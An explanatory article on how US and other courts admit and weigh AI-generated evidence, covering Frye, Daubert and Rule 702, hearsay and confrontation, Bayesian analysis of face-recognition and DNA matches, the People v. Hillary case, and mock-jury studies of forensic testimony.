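# How Courts and Juries Weigh AI-Generated Evidence

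## What is AI evidence, and who decides what it is worth?

AI evidence is a finding, analysis, image or text that an AI system produced and that a party offers in court to prove a fact. Examples include a face-recognition match between a suspect and a security-camera image, and a damages figure that an accountant calculated with a chatbot. Such material is AI evidence whether or not anyone discloses that AI was used.

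The judge first decides whether AI evidence is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it at all. The fact-finder then decides its weight, or how strongly it moves them towards a conclusion. The fact-finder may be a jury, a judge sitting alone, or a panel of judges and lay people.

Under Rule 104 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge in an American federal trial decides whether evidence is admissible, and both sides remain free to present the jury with evidence about its weight or credibility. A lawyer who fails to keep a finding out can therefore still attack it in front of the jury. In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both admissibility and weight, and has to disregard material that he or she has just read and ruled out.

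Judges require stronger proof for some kinds of evidence than for others. A party offering an ordinary exhibit need only authenticate it, which under Rule 901 means giving enough proof for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. A party offering an expert's opinion must persuade the judge that the opinion is probably reliable. The difference matters for AI because a printout can be the genuine output of a program and still be wrong, so it can meet the first standard and fail the second.

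### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The older American test for scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about a blood-pressure lie detector, a forerunner of the polygraph. The court in Washington, D.C. held that a technique must have gained general acceptance in its field before an expert may rely on it in court. Under *Frye*, a judge has to determine only whether the relevant scientists think the science is sound, not whether it is. The test is simple to apply, but it keeps out good new methods and lets in poor ones that a field has grown used to. Applying it to AI also requires someone to choose the relevant field, and software engineers and police face examiners might disagree about the same program.

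Frye was the dominant test for seventy years, and some state courts, including New York's, still apply it. Federal courts dropped it after the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* in 1993. Two families had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, over their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The lower courts excluded that testimony because the methods lacked general acceptance. The Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had replaced Frye.

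In its place they gave trial judges the job now known as gatekeeping: excluding expert evidence that nobody has shown to be reliable. They listed considerations that would often bear on it, which lawyers call the Daubert factors:

- whether anyone can test the technique, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control how people use it
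- whether the relevant scientists widely accept it

The list is flexible, and judges are supposed to apply it to the expert's method, not the conclusion. A judge who thinks an expert used a sound method but reached the wrong conclusion should still let the jury hear the testimony. The Court expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof to deal with shaky testimony that judges admit. In 1999 it extended gatekeeping from scientific testimony to all expert testimony, according to the committee notes in the U.S. Code (2023).

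Rule 702 sets the federal standard for expert testimony. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the witness must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Suppose a company proves that its face-recognition program works well on sharp passport photographs, but the police run it on a night-time still from a ceiling camera. The method may be reliable while its application to this case remains in doubt. Rule-makers added the "more likely than not" wording in 2023 because many courts had been treating such doubts as questions of weight for the jury.

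### How an AI finding gets into court

Rule 702 governs the testimony of experts, so the protection it gives depends on who, if anyone, brings the finding into the courtroom.

AI evidence is best regulated when it comes in through an expert who used AI to reach an opinion. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a Delaware patent case that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discussed in its meeting papers, a damages expert valued eight patents with two commercial tools, one of them sold as AI-powered. He could not explain how one tool arrived at its scores. With the AI tool, he weighted every input equally, including the number of inventors on a patent, without giving a reason. The judge excluded his testimony. Even when a judge lets such an expert testify, the other side can question him or her. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar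 lawsuit whose use of ChatGPT to help create his report worked against him in the courtroom.

A finding can also be presented by a lay witness who ran the program without knowing how it works. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a person who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition system. The committee, which drafts the federal evidence rules and is chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, is concerned that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to this witness. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, goes further in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). He finds no rule that squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT had concluded the defendant did it. Rule 701 limits the opinions of lay witnesses, but an officer who repeats a program's conclusion is not offering her own opinion.

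The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Robert Gafford* (2025) shows how easily evidence from a device can be admitted this way, though the device was a tracking tag, not AI. Karen Ressel, who lived on Gafford's postal route in Missouri, had been missing mail for months. She mailed herself an envelope with an Apple AirTag inside and tracked it on her phone to what turned out to be Gafford's home. Gafford objected that she knew nothing about how the tag worked internally. The appeals court upheld her testimony because she had used AirTags to find her children and had first mailed one to her brother-in-law's house and watched it arrive. The result was sensible on these facts, since Ressel knew where the trial envelope was supposed to go and could check the tag's reported location against it. Postal agents also later found another test envelope in Gafford's glove compartment. An officer who gets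 a name from a face-recognition search usually has no such check, and the low standard for authentication would not require anyone to supply one.

Since December 2017, according to the Federal Judicial Center, a party has been able to authenticate electronic evidence with a written certificate instead of testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records from a process or system that "produces an accurate result", provided that a qualified person certifies this and the other side gets notice. Judges sometimes scrutinize these certificates. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on the rule for authenticating the output of a process or system, describes a Mississippi federal court that refused to treat data on a delivery truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A certificate settles only that the record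 is authentic. A party who thinks the output is wrong has to raise that separately, and has no witness on the stand to question about it.

Lastly, the court may not know whether AI played any part. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from an encrypted phone network. Defence experts said someone had probably used AI to build the spreadsheets. The prosecutors had only a certificate to authenticate the spreadsheets, and said they had no technical knowledge of how the police had captured and decrypted the messages. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof that they were authentic, and so did not have to decide whether AI was involved.

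Deepfakes, which are convincing fabricated images, audio or video, pose a more serious version of the same difficulty. Furman cites a survey of federal judges in which only fifteen reported having dealt with a deepfake issue. That suggests such disputes are still rare, although the survey would miss fakes that nobody challenged. AI can also shape a witness's testimony without the court seeing it. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a British trial stopped after it emerged that the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents.

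### Hearsay, confrontation and the missing witness

The law already has a rule for claims made by someone who is not in court. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. If a neighbour told an officer that the defendant broke the window, the officer generally cannot repeat this to the jury as proof. The neighbour has to testify so that the other side can question her to test her eyesight, memory and honesty.

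The hearsay rule does not cover software output, because Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* asserts. Furman's committee doubts that rewording the definition would help. Cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay, and nobody can cross-examine a program. It has taken no oath and has no reputation to lose, and bringing it to court does not produce anyone who can answer for it.

Bellin draws the opposite conclusion and would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. That would exclude the officer's ChatGPT verdict by default, while the exceptions would still let in some AI statements. Much depends on how well those exceptions suit a machine. The exception for "excited utterances" assumes that a shocked person has no time to lie, which doesn't apply to software. The catch-all in Rule 807 is more promising because it requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness,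 which a record of accurate test results could supply. A judge applying it would ask much the same questions as under Rule 702.

In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution also gives the accused the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him", which includes the right to cross-examine them. This right often covers the prosecution's forensic experts. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a stand-in expert may not pass on to the jury an absent analyst's testimonial statements about a drug test. It is doubtful that defendants have the same right when a program did the analysis. John Siffert, a lawyer on the federal committee, and two co-authors argue that confrontation rules do not apply because machine output is not testimony. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) treats a constitutional challenge as a real possibility and raises a practical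 objection about impeachment, which means attacking a witness's credibility: "how do you impeach a system you know nothing about?"

There are partial substitutes for cross-examining a program. An opponent can call an expert to criticise it, or show that it gave inconsistent answers before. They can also give it the same input a thousand times and count the errors, which would be impractical with a human witness. In a 2024 dispute over a family trust, a New York judge tried a small version of this test on Microsoft's Copilot and got a different figure each time. All of these methods require access to the program and someone with the skill and money to use it, so they cost a defendant much more than cross-examination.

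### Fact-finders outside the United States

The distinction between admissibility and weight matters most where different people decide each. In England, as in the United States, twelve jurors decide the most serious criminal cases and the judge rules on what they may hear, but the English judge also sums up the evidence before they deliberate. In Japan, since 2009, panels that normally have three professional judges and six citizens have decided guilt and sentence together in the most serious crimes. The professional judges alone rule on admissibility, then weigh the evidence with the citizens. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, judges decide most cases, often choose the expert themselves, and have fewer rules for excluding evidence, so nearly everything depends on how much weight they give it.

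Most research on how people weigh forensic evidence uses mock-jury experiments, in which volunteers read or watch versions of a trial that differ in one respect and then give verdicts or ratings. The results should apply fairly well to an English jury. They are a weaker guide to a Japanese panel, where a professional judge can correct misunderstandings during deliberations, and weaker still for a German judge who has read hundreds of expert reports.

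### Overtrust, undertrust and blanket scepticism

A fact-finder gives evidence calibrated weight when that weight matches how often evidence of its kind is right. Overtrust means giving a finding more weight than its accuracy warrants, and undertrust means giving it less. A safeguard such as a judge's warning should reduce both. It can do so if it produces sensitivity, meaning that people give strong evidence more weight and weak evidence less, but not if it produces only blanket scepticism, meaning that they give all evidence less weight.

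In a hypothetical case, two voice-matching programs each report that the defendant is the caller on a recording. The strong program is correct in 95 of every 100 matches it reports, and the weak program in 60. Jurors who know nothing about either program think both matches are 85% likely to be right. The judge then gives one of two warnings.

| | Correct matches per 100 | Jurors' belief before any warning | After a warning that produces sensitivity | After a warning that produces blanket scepticism |
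|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong program | 95 | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Weak program | 60 | 85% | 65% | 65% |

Before any warning, jurors undertrust the strong program by 10 points and overtrust the weak one by 25, for a total error of 35. A warning that makes jurors sensitive to the difference between the programs cuts the total to 8. A warning that makes them sceptical of both leaves it at 35, because they are now nearly right about the weak program but undertrust the strong one by 30 points. This second warning doesn't help jurors tell the programs apart, though it might still be an improvement in a criminal trial if one thinks a false conviction is much worse than a false acquittal.

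The table also shows why researchers need to test a warning on strong evidence as well as weak. Both warnings bring belief in the weak program down to 65%, so a test on weak evidence alone could make either one look like a success and would not show which kind of warning it was.

Federal rule-makers have faced the same distinction in drafting advice to judges about AI. Under the wording that the committee tentatively approved in November 2025, judges would have told jurors not to assume that evidence is "reliable — or unreliable" just because a machine produced it. The May 2026 draft keeps the warning that machines make mistakes but drops the words "or unreliable". The newer version would give jurors a reason to trust a poor program less, but it would not discourage them from trusting a good one less too.

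## How much weight does an AI finding deserve?

To call a juror's trust in a finding too high or too low, one needs to know what the right level would have been. Probability theory supplies it for findings that link a person to a trace, such as a DNA or face match. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, takes a simple form when the belief is stated as odds:

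posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds reflect everything the fact-finder knows except the finding, and the posterior odds also take the finding into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the suspect left the trace than if someone else did.

Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, start with a juror who thinks there is a 20% chance that a suspect left a DNA sample, or odds of 1 to 4. A laboratory then reports a match, which was certain if the suspect is the source and had a 1 in 1,000 chance if he is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000, which raises the odds to 250 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. A juror who ends up more confident than that gives the match too much weight, and one who ends up less confident gives it too little.

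### How errors cap the likelihood ratio

A laboratory can report a match with an innocent person for two reasons. He may happen to share the DNA profile, with a probability of m. Or he may not share it, and the laboratory reports a match by mistake. The probability of that mistake is the false-positive rate, f. Assuming that the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio is:

LR = 1 / [m + f(1 − m)]

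When m is much smaller than f, the likelihood ratio is close to 1/f, however rare the profile is. If m is one in a billion and f is one in a thousand, the ratio is about 1,000, not a billion. Making the DNA test a thousand times more discriminating would barely change the ratio.

The table applies the formula to a one-in-a-billion profile and shows the resulting probability that the suspect is the source.

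| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Fairly strong other evidence (prior odds 2 to 1) | Weak other evidence (1 to 100) | Almost no other evidence (1 to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.95% | 91% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99.5% | 50% | 9% |

The false-positive rate hardly matters when the other evidence is strong, but it can decide the case when that evidence is weak. Police often have little other evidence against suspects they find by searching a database. If one accepts Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, a juror needs odds of guilt of at least 10 to 1 to convict. With almost no other evidence, a one-in-a-billion match barely reaches those odds if the false-positive rate is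 1 in 10,000.

If a laboratory wrongly reports a match 1% of the time, a reported match can still be only 9% likely to be right, as the bottom right cell of the table shows. It is easy to assume that the match is 99% likely to be right, a mistake Thompson and colleagues call the false positive fallacy.

When the paper was written, courts often refused to admit a DNA match without an estimate of m, the probability of a coincidental match, but no court had rejected one for lack of an estimate of f, the probability of a false positive. Commentators put f between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, based on limited data. Ordinary mistakes could cause these errors. Philadelphia's crime laboratory once switched the samples of a rape defendant and the victim, and reported the victim's own DNA as a possible match to the defendant.

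An average error rate can be a poor guide to a particular case, which is a reason to adjust f rather than leave it out. A database search, for instance, makes a sample switch less likely because laboratories usually test the two samples at different times. Repeat testing also lowers f, since two independent tests that each err 1 time in 100 will both err only 1 time in 10,000. Repeat testing helps less with software, because running the same program twice on the same poor image will usually repeat the mistake.

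### What a face search can prove

A face-recognition program scores how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that pass it. This one number covers both false matches between lookalikes and false matches caused by error. To search a database, or gallery, the program compares the photograph with every face in it, and each comparison is another chance of a false match.

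Suppose police search a gallery of 10 million people with a program that makes one false match per million comparisons. The search will return about ten wrong candidates. If there is a 50% chance that the person in the photograph is in the gallery, it will also return an average of 0.5 correct candidates. Each candidate then has about a 5% chance of being correct (0.5 out of 10.5). The odds formula gives the same answer: each person in the gallery starts with a 1 in 20 million chance of being the one in the photograph, and a likelihood ratio of a million raises the odds to 1 to 20. If separate phone records put a candidate at the scene, and only one person in 2,000 would have been there by chance, the odds rise to 100 to 1 in favor.

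These figures are illustrative. The false match rate of one in a million is the default in the one-to-one tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Those tests check whether two photographs show the same person. An agency searching millions of faces would usually raise the threshold, because the chance of a false match grows with the number of faces searched. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation, gives the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one false match as 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N, where N is the size of the gallery. At a rate of one in a million, a casino with a list of 500 banned people would get a false alarm in 1 search out of 2,000, or five a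 day with 10,000 visitors. With a gallery of 10 million people, almost every search for someone not in it would return a false match.

The best programs do far better with a stricter threshold. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the gallery, at a setting where 1 in 1,000 searches for absent people wrongly returned a candidate. If there is again an even chance that the right person is in the gallery, a candidate returned at that setting is right more than 99% of the time.

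Police often use no threshold. In what NIST calls investigation mode, the program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, for a human to review. A search for someone who is not in the gallery then returns only wrong candidates. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* describes a program from Keyless that ranked the right person first in 99.93% of investigation-mode searches, using webcam images and 1.6 million mugshots. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery. If half the people police search for are not, the top candidate is right about 50% of the time, before considering the match score. A lawyer who hears "99.93% accurate" should ask how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery.

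Accuracy has improved quickly. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of 2024 symposium slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, shows one developer's miss rate falling from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023 when searching a gallery of 1.6 million people, with false alarms in 1% of searches. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest search tests, including one with 12 million people. The announcement doesn't include the error rates that a court would need.

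Even a good average error rate can be a poor guide to the defendant's case. Grother reports that a 2023 program, using the same threshold for everyone, falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 but about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The likelihood ratio of a match therefore falls from about 16,000 to 72. Poor images can cause false matches as well as missed ones, and a face only 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a stranger's.

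### People v. Hillary: two programs, one sample

The formula needs error rates, and a New York murder case shows what happens when nobody has measured them for the work in question. In October 2011 someone strangled a 12-year-old boy in his home in Potsdam. Police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother. The state police laboratory ruled him out as a source of every DNA sample it could compare except a mixture from under the boy's fingernails, for which its result was inconclusive.

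Prosecutors then turned to probabilistic genotyping, software that computes a likelihood ratio for whether a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. It uses statistical modelling and does not learn from examples as some AI does, but it raises the same problem of trusting a calculation that a jury cannot follow. The trial judge's ruling, *Decision & Order* (Catena, 2016), records that a program called TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result. A second program, STRmix, produced a likelihood ratio of 526,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor, according to STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*. For a juror who began at odds of 1 to 1,000 that Hillary's DNA was in the sample, the STRmix result would raise the probability to 99.8%, while an inconclusive result would leave the odds roughly unchanged.

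Judge Felix Catena found that scientists generally accepted the DNA analysis program STRmix, but he excluded its result because the police laboratory had never validated the program for its own equipment by testing it on samples with known answers. John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix who ran the analysis, had to borrow some settings from other laboratories. He also set the rate of stray DNA in samples to zero, although a higher rate would have helped the defendant, Hillary. Buckleton acknowledged that this was only the next best practice, but said he expected the program to tolerate small inaccuracies.

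He had also calculated a simpler statistic from the same data and got 39 million. The judge excluded that too, after Buckleton testified that the method was unfair to the defendant in these circumstances because it could not account for parts of Hillary's profile missing from the sample.

The two companies still disagreed after the judge acquitted Hillary in September 2016. *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016), a statement from TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, went further than the court's "inconclusive" and claimed that using all the data showed he "wasn't there". In a slide presentation, Cybergenetics (2016) said that STRmix's figure had fallen from ten million to ten thousand when its developers removed certain peaks from the data. STRmix replied that its figure was sensible because eleven of Hillary's genetic variants appeared in the sample and no variants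 were left unexplained.

Both companies had a product to sell, and the case cannot settle which company was right because nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the sample. Only tests on samples with known contributors could settle the dispute. The lack of those tests also affects how large the likelihood ratio should be. The figure of 526,000 accounts for coincidence, but not for the chance that borrowed settings or a handling mistake made the whole result wrong. If that chance were even 1 in 1,000, the formula would cap the likelihood ratio at just under 1,000.

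### Validation covers one version, one task and one set of conditions

Catena's ruling distinguished general testing of a program from testing in the laboratory that uses it. The accreditation rules he cited required a laboratory to test its procedure on the range of mixtures it encounters in real cases and to use the results to define the procedure's limits. The fingernail sample contained about 100 parts of the victim's DNA to one part of anyone else's, so success with evenly balanced mixtures would be weak evidence of reliability on that sample.

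A NIST test of how well an AI program compares two passport photographs does not show that the program can search 10 million faces. Progress has also been uneven. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk from the American vendor ROC, Klare (2025) reported that one-to-one accuracy on mugshots had barely changed in three years, while errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees had fallen by more than two-thirds.

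A new version of a face recognition program can give a different result for the same photographs. Grother uses two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. Scores also change between newer versions. IDEMIA's 2021 version gave the pair 7,439 and its 2024 version gave 6,804, while Paravision's score rose from 0.383 to 0.412. These scores have no common scale and are not probabilities, so a threshold that suited one version may produce a different false match rate in the next.

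This is a bigger problem for general-purpose AI models, which developers replace within months. A criminal case can take years to reach trial, and by then the version that produced the finding may no longer be available for testing. The replacement may be better on average, but testing it doesn't establish the error rate of the earlier version. A laboratory or police force that wants its findings to carry weight should record the exact version and settings, and keep a copy of the model that the other side can test.

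### When a program deserves more weight than an expert

An AI finding deserves more weight than a human expert's opinion if the program makes fewer false matches than the expert in tests on similar cases. Suppose an examiner wrongly matches 1 in 50 pairs of strangers and a program 1 in 10,000. The examiner's match can multiply the odds that the two are the same person by at most 50, and the program's by at most 10,000. The examiner's confidence and years of experience affect these limits only through the error rate.

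Programs have this advantage in comparing unfamiliar faces. Grother concludes that they are far better at it than people, especially when the people are tired, rushed, untrained or looking at faces from a group they rarely see. He cites a 2018 study in which trained examiners did about as well as "super-recognizers", people with a natural talent for faces, and ability varied widely within each group. An examiner's job title is therefore a weak guide to their accuracy.

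People may still do better than programs with faces they know well, with twins and siblings, and in ruling someone out by a small feature such as a mole. In NIST's slides, ten programs searched 12 million mugshots for a match to a photograph of staff member Mei Ngan's sister, and all ten put Ngan first, though with weak scores. Their agreement added little evidence because the sisters' resemblance misled them all. Resemblance can also mislead a person who reviews the top candidate, because the program has picked one of the most similar faces among millions. This is one way a face search can lead to a wrongful arrest, even when a person checks the result.

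Many AI findings have no known error rate. An officer might testify that a chatbot concluded the defendant was guilty, but nobody knows how often the chatbot is right about such questions, so there is no basis for a likelihood ratio. The fact-finder should give weight only to reasons in the chatbot's answer that they can check against the evidence themselves.

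## Do jurors give forensic experts too much weight?

Jurors rarely have the figures that the odds formula needs, so they have to decide how far to believe a witness's description of a result. Psychologists and lawyers have studied these decisions in mock-jury experiments, mostly about human experts who compare fingerprints, hair, bite marks or DNA. The results do not support a general claim that jurors trust such experts too much. Jurors tend to give any unqualified statement of a match similar weight, however good the science behind it, and they often give strong statistics less weight than the formula implies.

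### The wording of a match

Examiners who compare fingerprints, hair or bite marks have traditionally had no measured probability to report, so they describe their conclusions in words. In 2009 the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, warned that terms such as "match" and "identical" could have a "profound effect" on jurors.

Dawn McQuiston-Surrett and Michael Saks found some support for this worry in a 2008 experiment, which Garrett and Mitchell (2013) summarise in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*. A forensic dentist's testimony had more effect on mock jurors when he said the defendant's teeth "matched" a bite mark, or were "consistent with" it, than when he called a match "probable" or a "reasonable scientific certainty". Experts regard the last two phrases as stronger, so the jurors ranked the statements in the wrong order.

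In their 2009 experiment, some participants read that the defendant's hair was a "match" for hair from the crime scene, or "similar in all microscopic characteristics". Others read a probability, such as the examiner's estimate of the chance that a random person's hair would share those features. The first group thought it more likely that the hair was the defendant's, and ASU News' *Saks co-authors forensic science article* reports that this kind of wording did more damage to the defence. An examiner who says "match" has no more information than one who gives the probability, so the extra weight had no basis in the evidence. According to Wachtel (2017), a psychologist who drew lessons for trial lawyers from the study, the two phrases affected judges' estimates of guilt much less than jurors'.

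Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell then tried a wider range of phrases on 1,252 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Just under half were American and most of the rest were Indian. Everyone read a paragraph about a masked man who robbed a convenience store and a suspect police arrested nearby. A control group read nothing more. The other fifteen groups each read a different version of a fingerprint examiner's conclusion. The researchers modelled these versions on professional guidelines and real testimony. The table gives the average answers for five of these groups.

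| Examiner's conclusion | Likelihood that the defendant was the robber (1 to 7, where 4 is an even chance) | Probability that he left his prints at the scene |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 3.16 | not asked |
| The print matched the defendant's | 4.54 | 64% |
| It was his, and the chance of two people sharing a print is 1 in 10^86 | 4.57 | 67% |
| It was his, but could possibly have come from someone else | 3.50 | 49% |
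| The result was inconclusive | 3.03 | 38% |
| The print did not come from his left thumb | 3.06 | 42% |

Embellishing the claim of a match barely changed people's estimates. Across all the versions, they put the probability at 63% on average after a plain statement of a match and 65% after an embellished one. When the examiner conceded that someone else might have left the print, most of the effect of the match disappeared.

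Excluding the defendant's left thumb as the source of the print had surprisingly little effect. People who read about the exclusion thought he was about as likely to be the robber as did people who read nothing about fingerprints. They also put the chance that he had left prints at the scene at 42%. Some may have reasoned that he could have used another finger. Garrett and Mitchell suggest that participants may also have assumed that the prosecution would not have brought the case without other evidence.

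An average of 63% to 65% is probably too low for a fingerprint match. The control group put the chance that the defendant was guilty a little below 50%. A juror who began with a 1 in 3 chance that he had left the print and moved to 65% after hearing of the match would have given it a likelihood ratio of less than 4. That would be right only if examiners wrongly matched more than a quarter of the innocent people whose prints they compared. But individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, and some people were nearly certain.

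Despite this caution, about 93% of participants believed that every person's fingerprints are unique, which can make a match seem more reliable than it is. Even if no two people have the same fingerprints, a smudged partial print may not show enough detail for an examiner to tell two people apart.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 689 Americans. They moved the print to the robber's gun because some participants had pointed out that the defendant might have been a customer. Participants' average estimate of the probability that he had left the print rose to 76% when the examiner dismissed the risk of error, and was 68% when the examiner acknowledged it. The examiner's claim that any other source was a "practical impossibility" did not significantly change this estimate or ratings of guilt.

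These findings are easier to reconcile with the hair study if jurors mainly listen for whether the expert says the defendant is the source. In the hair study, one group heard something close to that and the other heard a probability. Most of the fingerprint phrases that Garrett and Mitchell compared identified the defendant as the source, in weaker or stronger terms. This reading also fits an experiment in *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*. People gave a fingerprint more weight when the examiner said he believed or knew the defendant was the source than when he offered a weaker conclusion, but how strongly he worded the identification made no difference. An exception is Jonathan Koehler's 2011 shoeprint study, which found no difference between a flat identification and a match statistic.

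### Jurors and match statistics

Some forensic scientists want examiners to report how strong a match is instead of declaring one. In *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018) tested how a nationally representative sample of jury-eligible American adults responded to each approach. Participants read about a robbery case in which the examiner either declared a match or described its statistical strength, in wording from a US military forensic centre. They gave similar ratings when the examiner declared a match and when the statistics were strong. They gave lower ratings when the statistics were weaker, but did not otherwise distinguish between prints with different match probabilities.

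Some of this apparent insensitivity is defensible, because the chance of examiner error limits how much weight a likelihood ratio deserves. A juror who thinks examiners wrongly report a match 1 time in 100 should treat a reported ratio of 1,000 as about 91 and a ratio of 100,000 as about 100, giving the two reports nearly the same weight. The same juror should still give much less weight to a reported ratio of 10, which is worth about 9. The ratings alone don't show whether participants reasoned this way or just heard several large numbers as "a lot".

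Jurors come closer to the weight that Bayes' theorem prescribes when the evidence is DNA, whose statistics are better established. *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* (Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson, 2013) reports two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with members of a county jury pool, on how much weight people gave a DNA match in a hypothetical criminal case. The group averages were generally consistent with the theorem, although people overvalued the DNA evidence in some conditions.

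Other researchers have more often found that people give forensic evidence too little weight. In slides on the Department of Justice's website, William Thompson, who also co-wrote the 2003 paper on false positives, says that many studies have reported people giving it less weight than Bayes' theorem implies. He warns that the researchers' models may have left out relevant considerations. A researcher who ignored laboratory errors, for instance, would wrongly conclude that a juror who allowed for a sample switch had undervalued the evidence.

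Thompson also says in the slides that people generally respond to match probabilities in the right direction, giving a match more weight when the profile is rarer. The evidence on likelihood ratios is mixed, and early findings that people were insensitive to them have not held up more generally. Morrison, Bali and colleagues point out in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* that much of the research concerns expressions of evidential strength in general rather than likelihood ratios in particular.

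### When weak evidence backfires

Weak evidence can move jurors in the wrong direction. The National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes a study by the psychologist Kristy Martire in which an expert's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4.5. When mock jurors saw the number, they thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, as they should have. When they saw the recommended verbal equivalent, "weak or limited" evidence, they thought him less likely to be guilty.

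A likelihood ratio of 4.5 is modest, but it raises a 20% probability to 53%. A juror who responds by lowering the probability has treated evidence against the defendant as evidence for him. Jurors may do this because they expect the prosecution to bring its best evidence, so "weak" suggests that nothing better exists. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) studied this "weak evidence effect" in two experiments with undergraduates and online recruits. The effect is a problem for examiners who want to be modest, because accurately labeling a finding as weak can lead jurors to misread it.

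### Experience, credentials and a good explanation

To weigh a forensic finding accurately, jurors should care more about whether the method has been tested than about who presents it. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), Koehler, Saks, McQuiston and Schweitzer examined whether they do. They varied whether scientists had tested the method, how experienced the examiner was, and how sophisticated the technology was. They ran one experiment online and the other as a realistic jury simulation with actual jurors or adults eligible for jury service.

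The examiner's background and experience had a large, consistent effect on how strong people thought the evidence was, while the sophistication of the technology had no effect. Scientific testing made some difference online but none in the realistic simulation, where the lack of effect matters more. The mock jurors therefore relied on experience, a weak guide to accuracy, and mostly ignored test results.

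*Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes another project led by Schweitzer, in which juries watched a filmed dramatisation of a criminal trial involving fingerprints or a bite mark and then deliberated. Again, the examiner's experience seemed to influence jurors more than the validation of the method, but experience did not seem to affect the juries' verdicts. The two publications may describe some of the same juries, so they should not count as two independent confirmations.

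*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) is the largest recent test of what makes an expert persuasive. It reports three experiments, with 464, 651 and 738 people. All three used a murder case, adapted from a real one, in which an expert linked the defendant to DNA on the handle of the victim's car door. The researchers varied the expert's sex, whether the expert had a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, and whether the expert had handled the evidence or only supervised the laboratory.

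Participants consistently thought experts with doctorates had more expertise, but this did not change their verdicts. Hands-on contact with the evidence made a guilty verdict more likely in the first experiment and had no effect in the second. Gender had no effect on verdicts. The one consistent predictor of verdicts was how satisfying people found the explanation, which they rated from 1 to 7. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 1.88 in the first experiment, 1.53 in the second and 1.44 in the third. A factor of 1.88 would raise a juror's chance of voting guilty from 50% to 65%.

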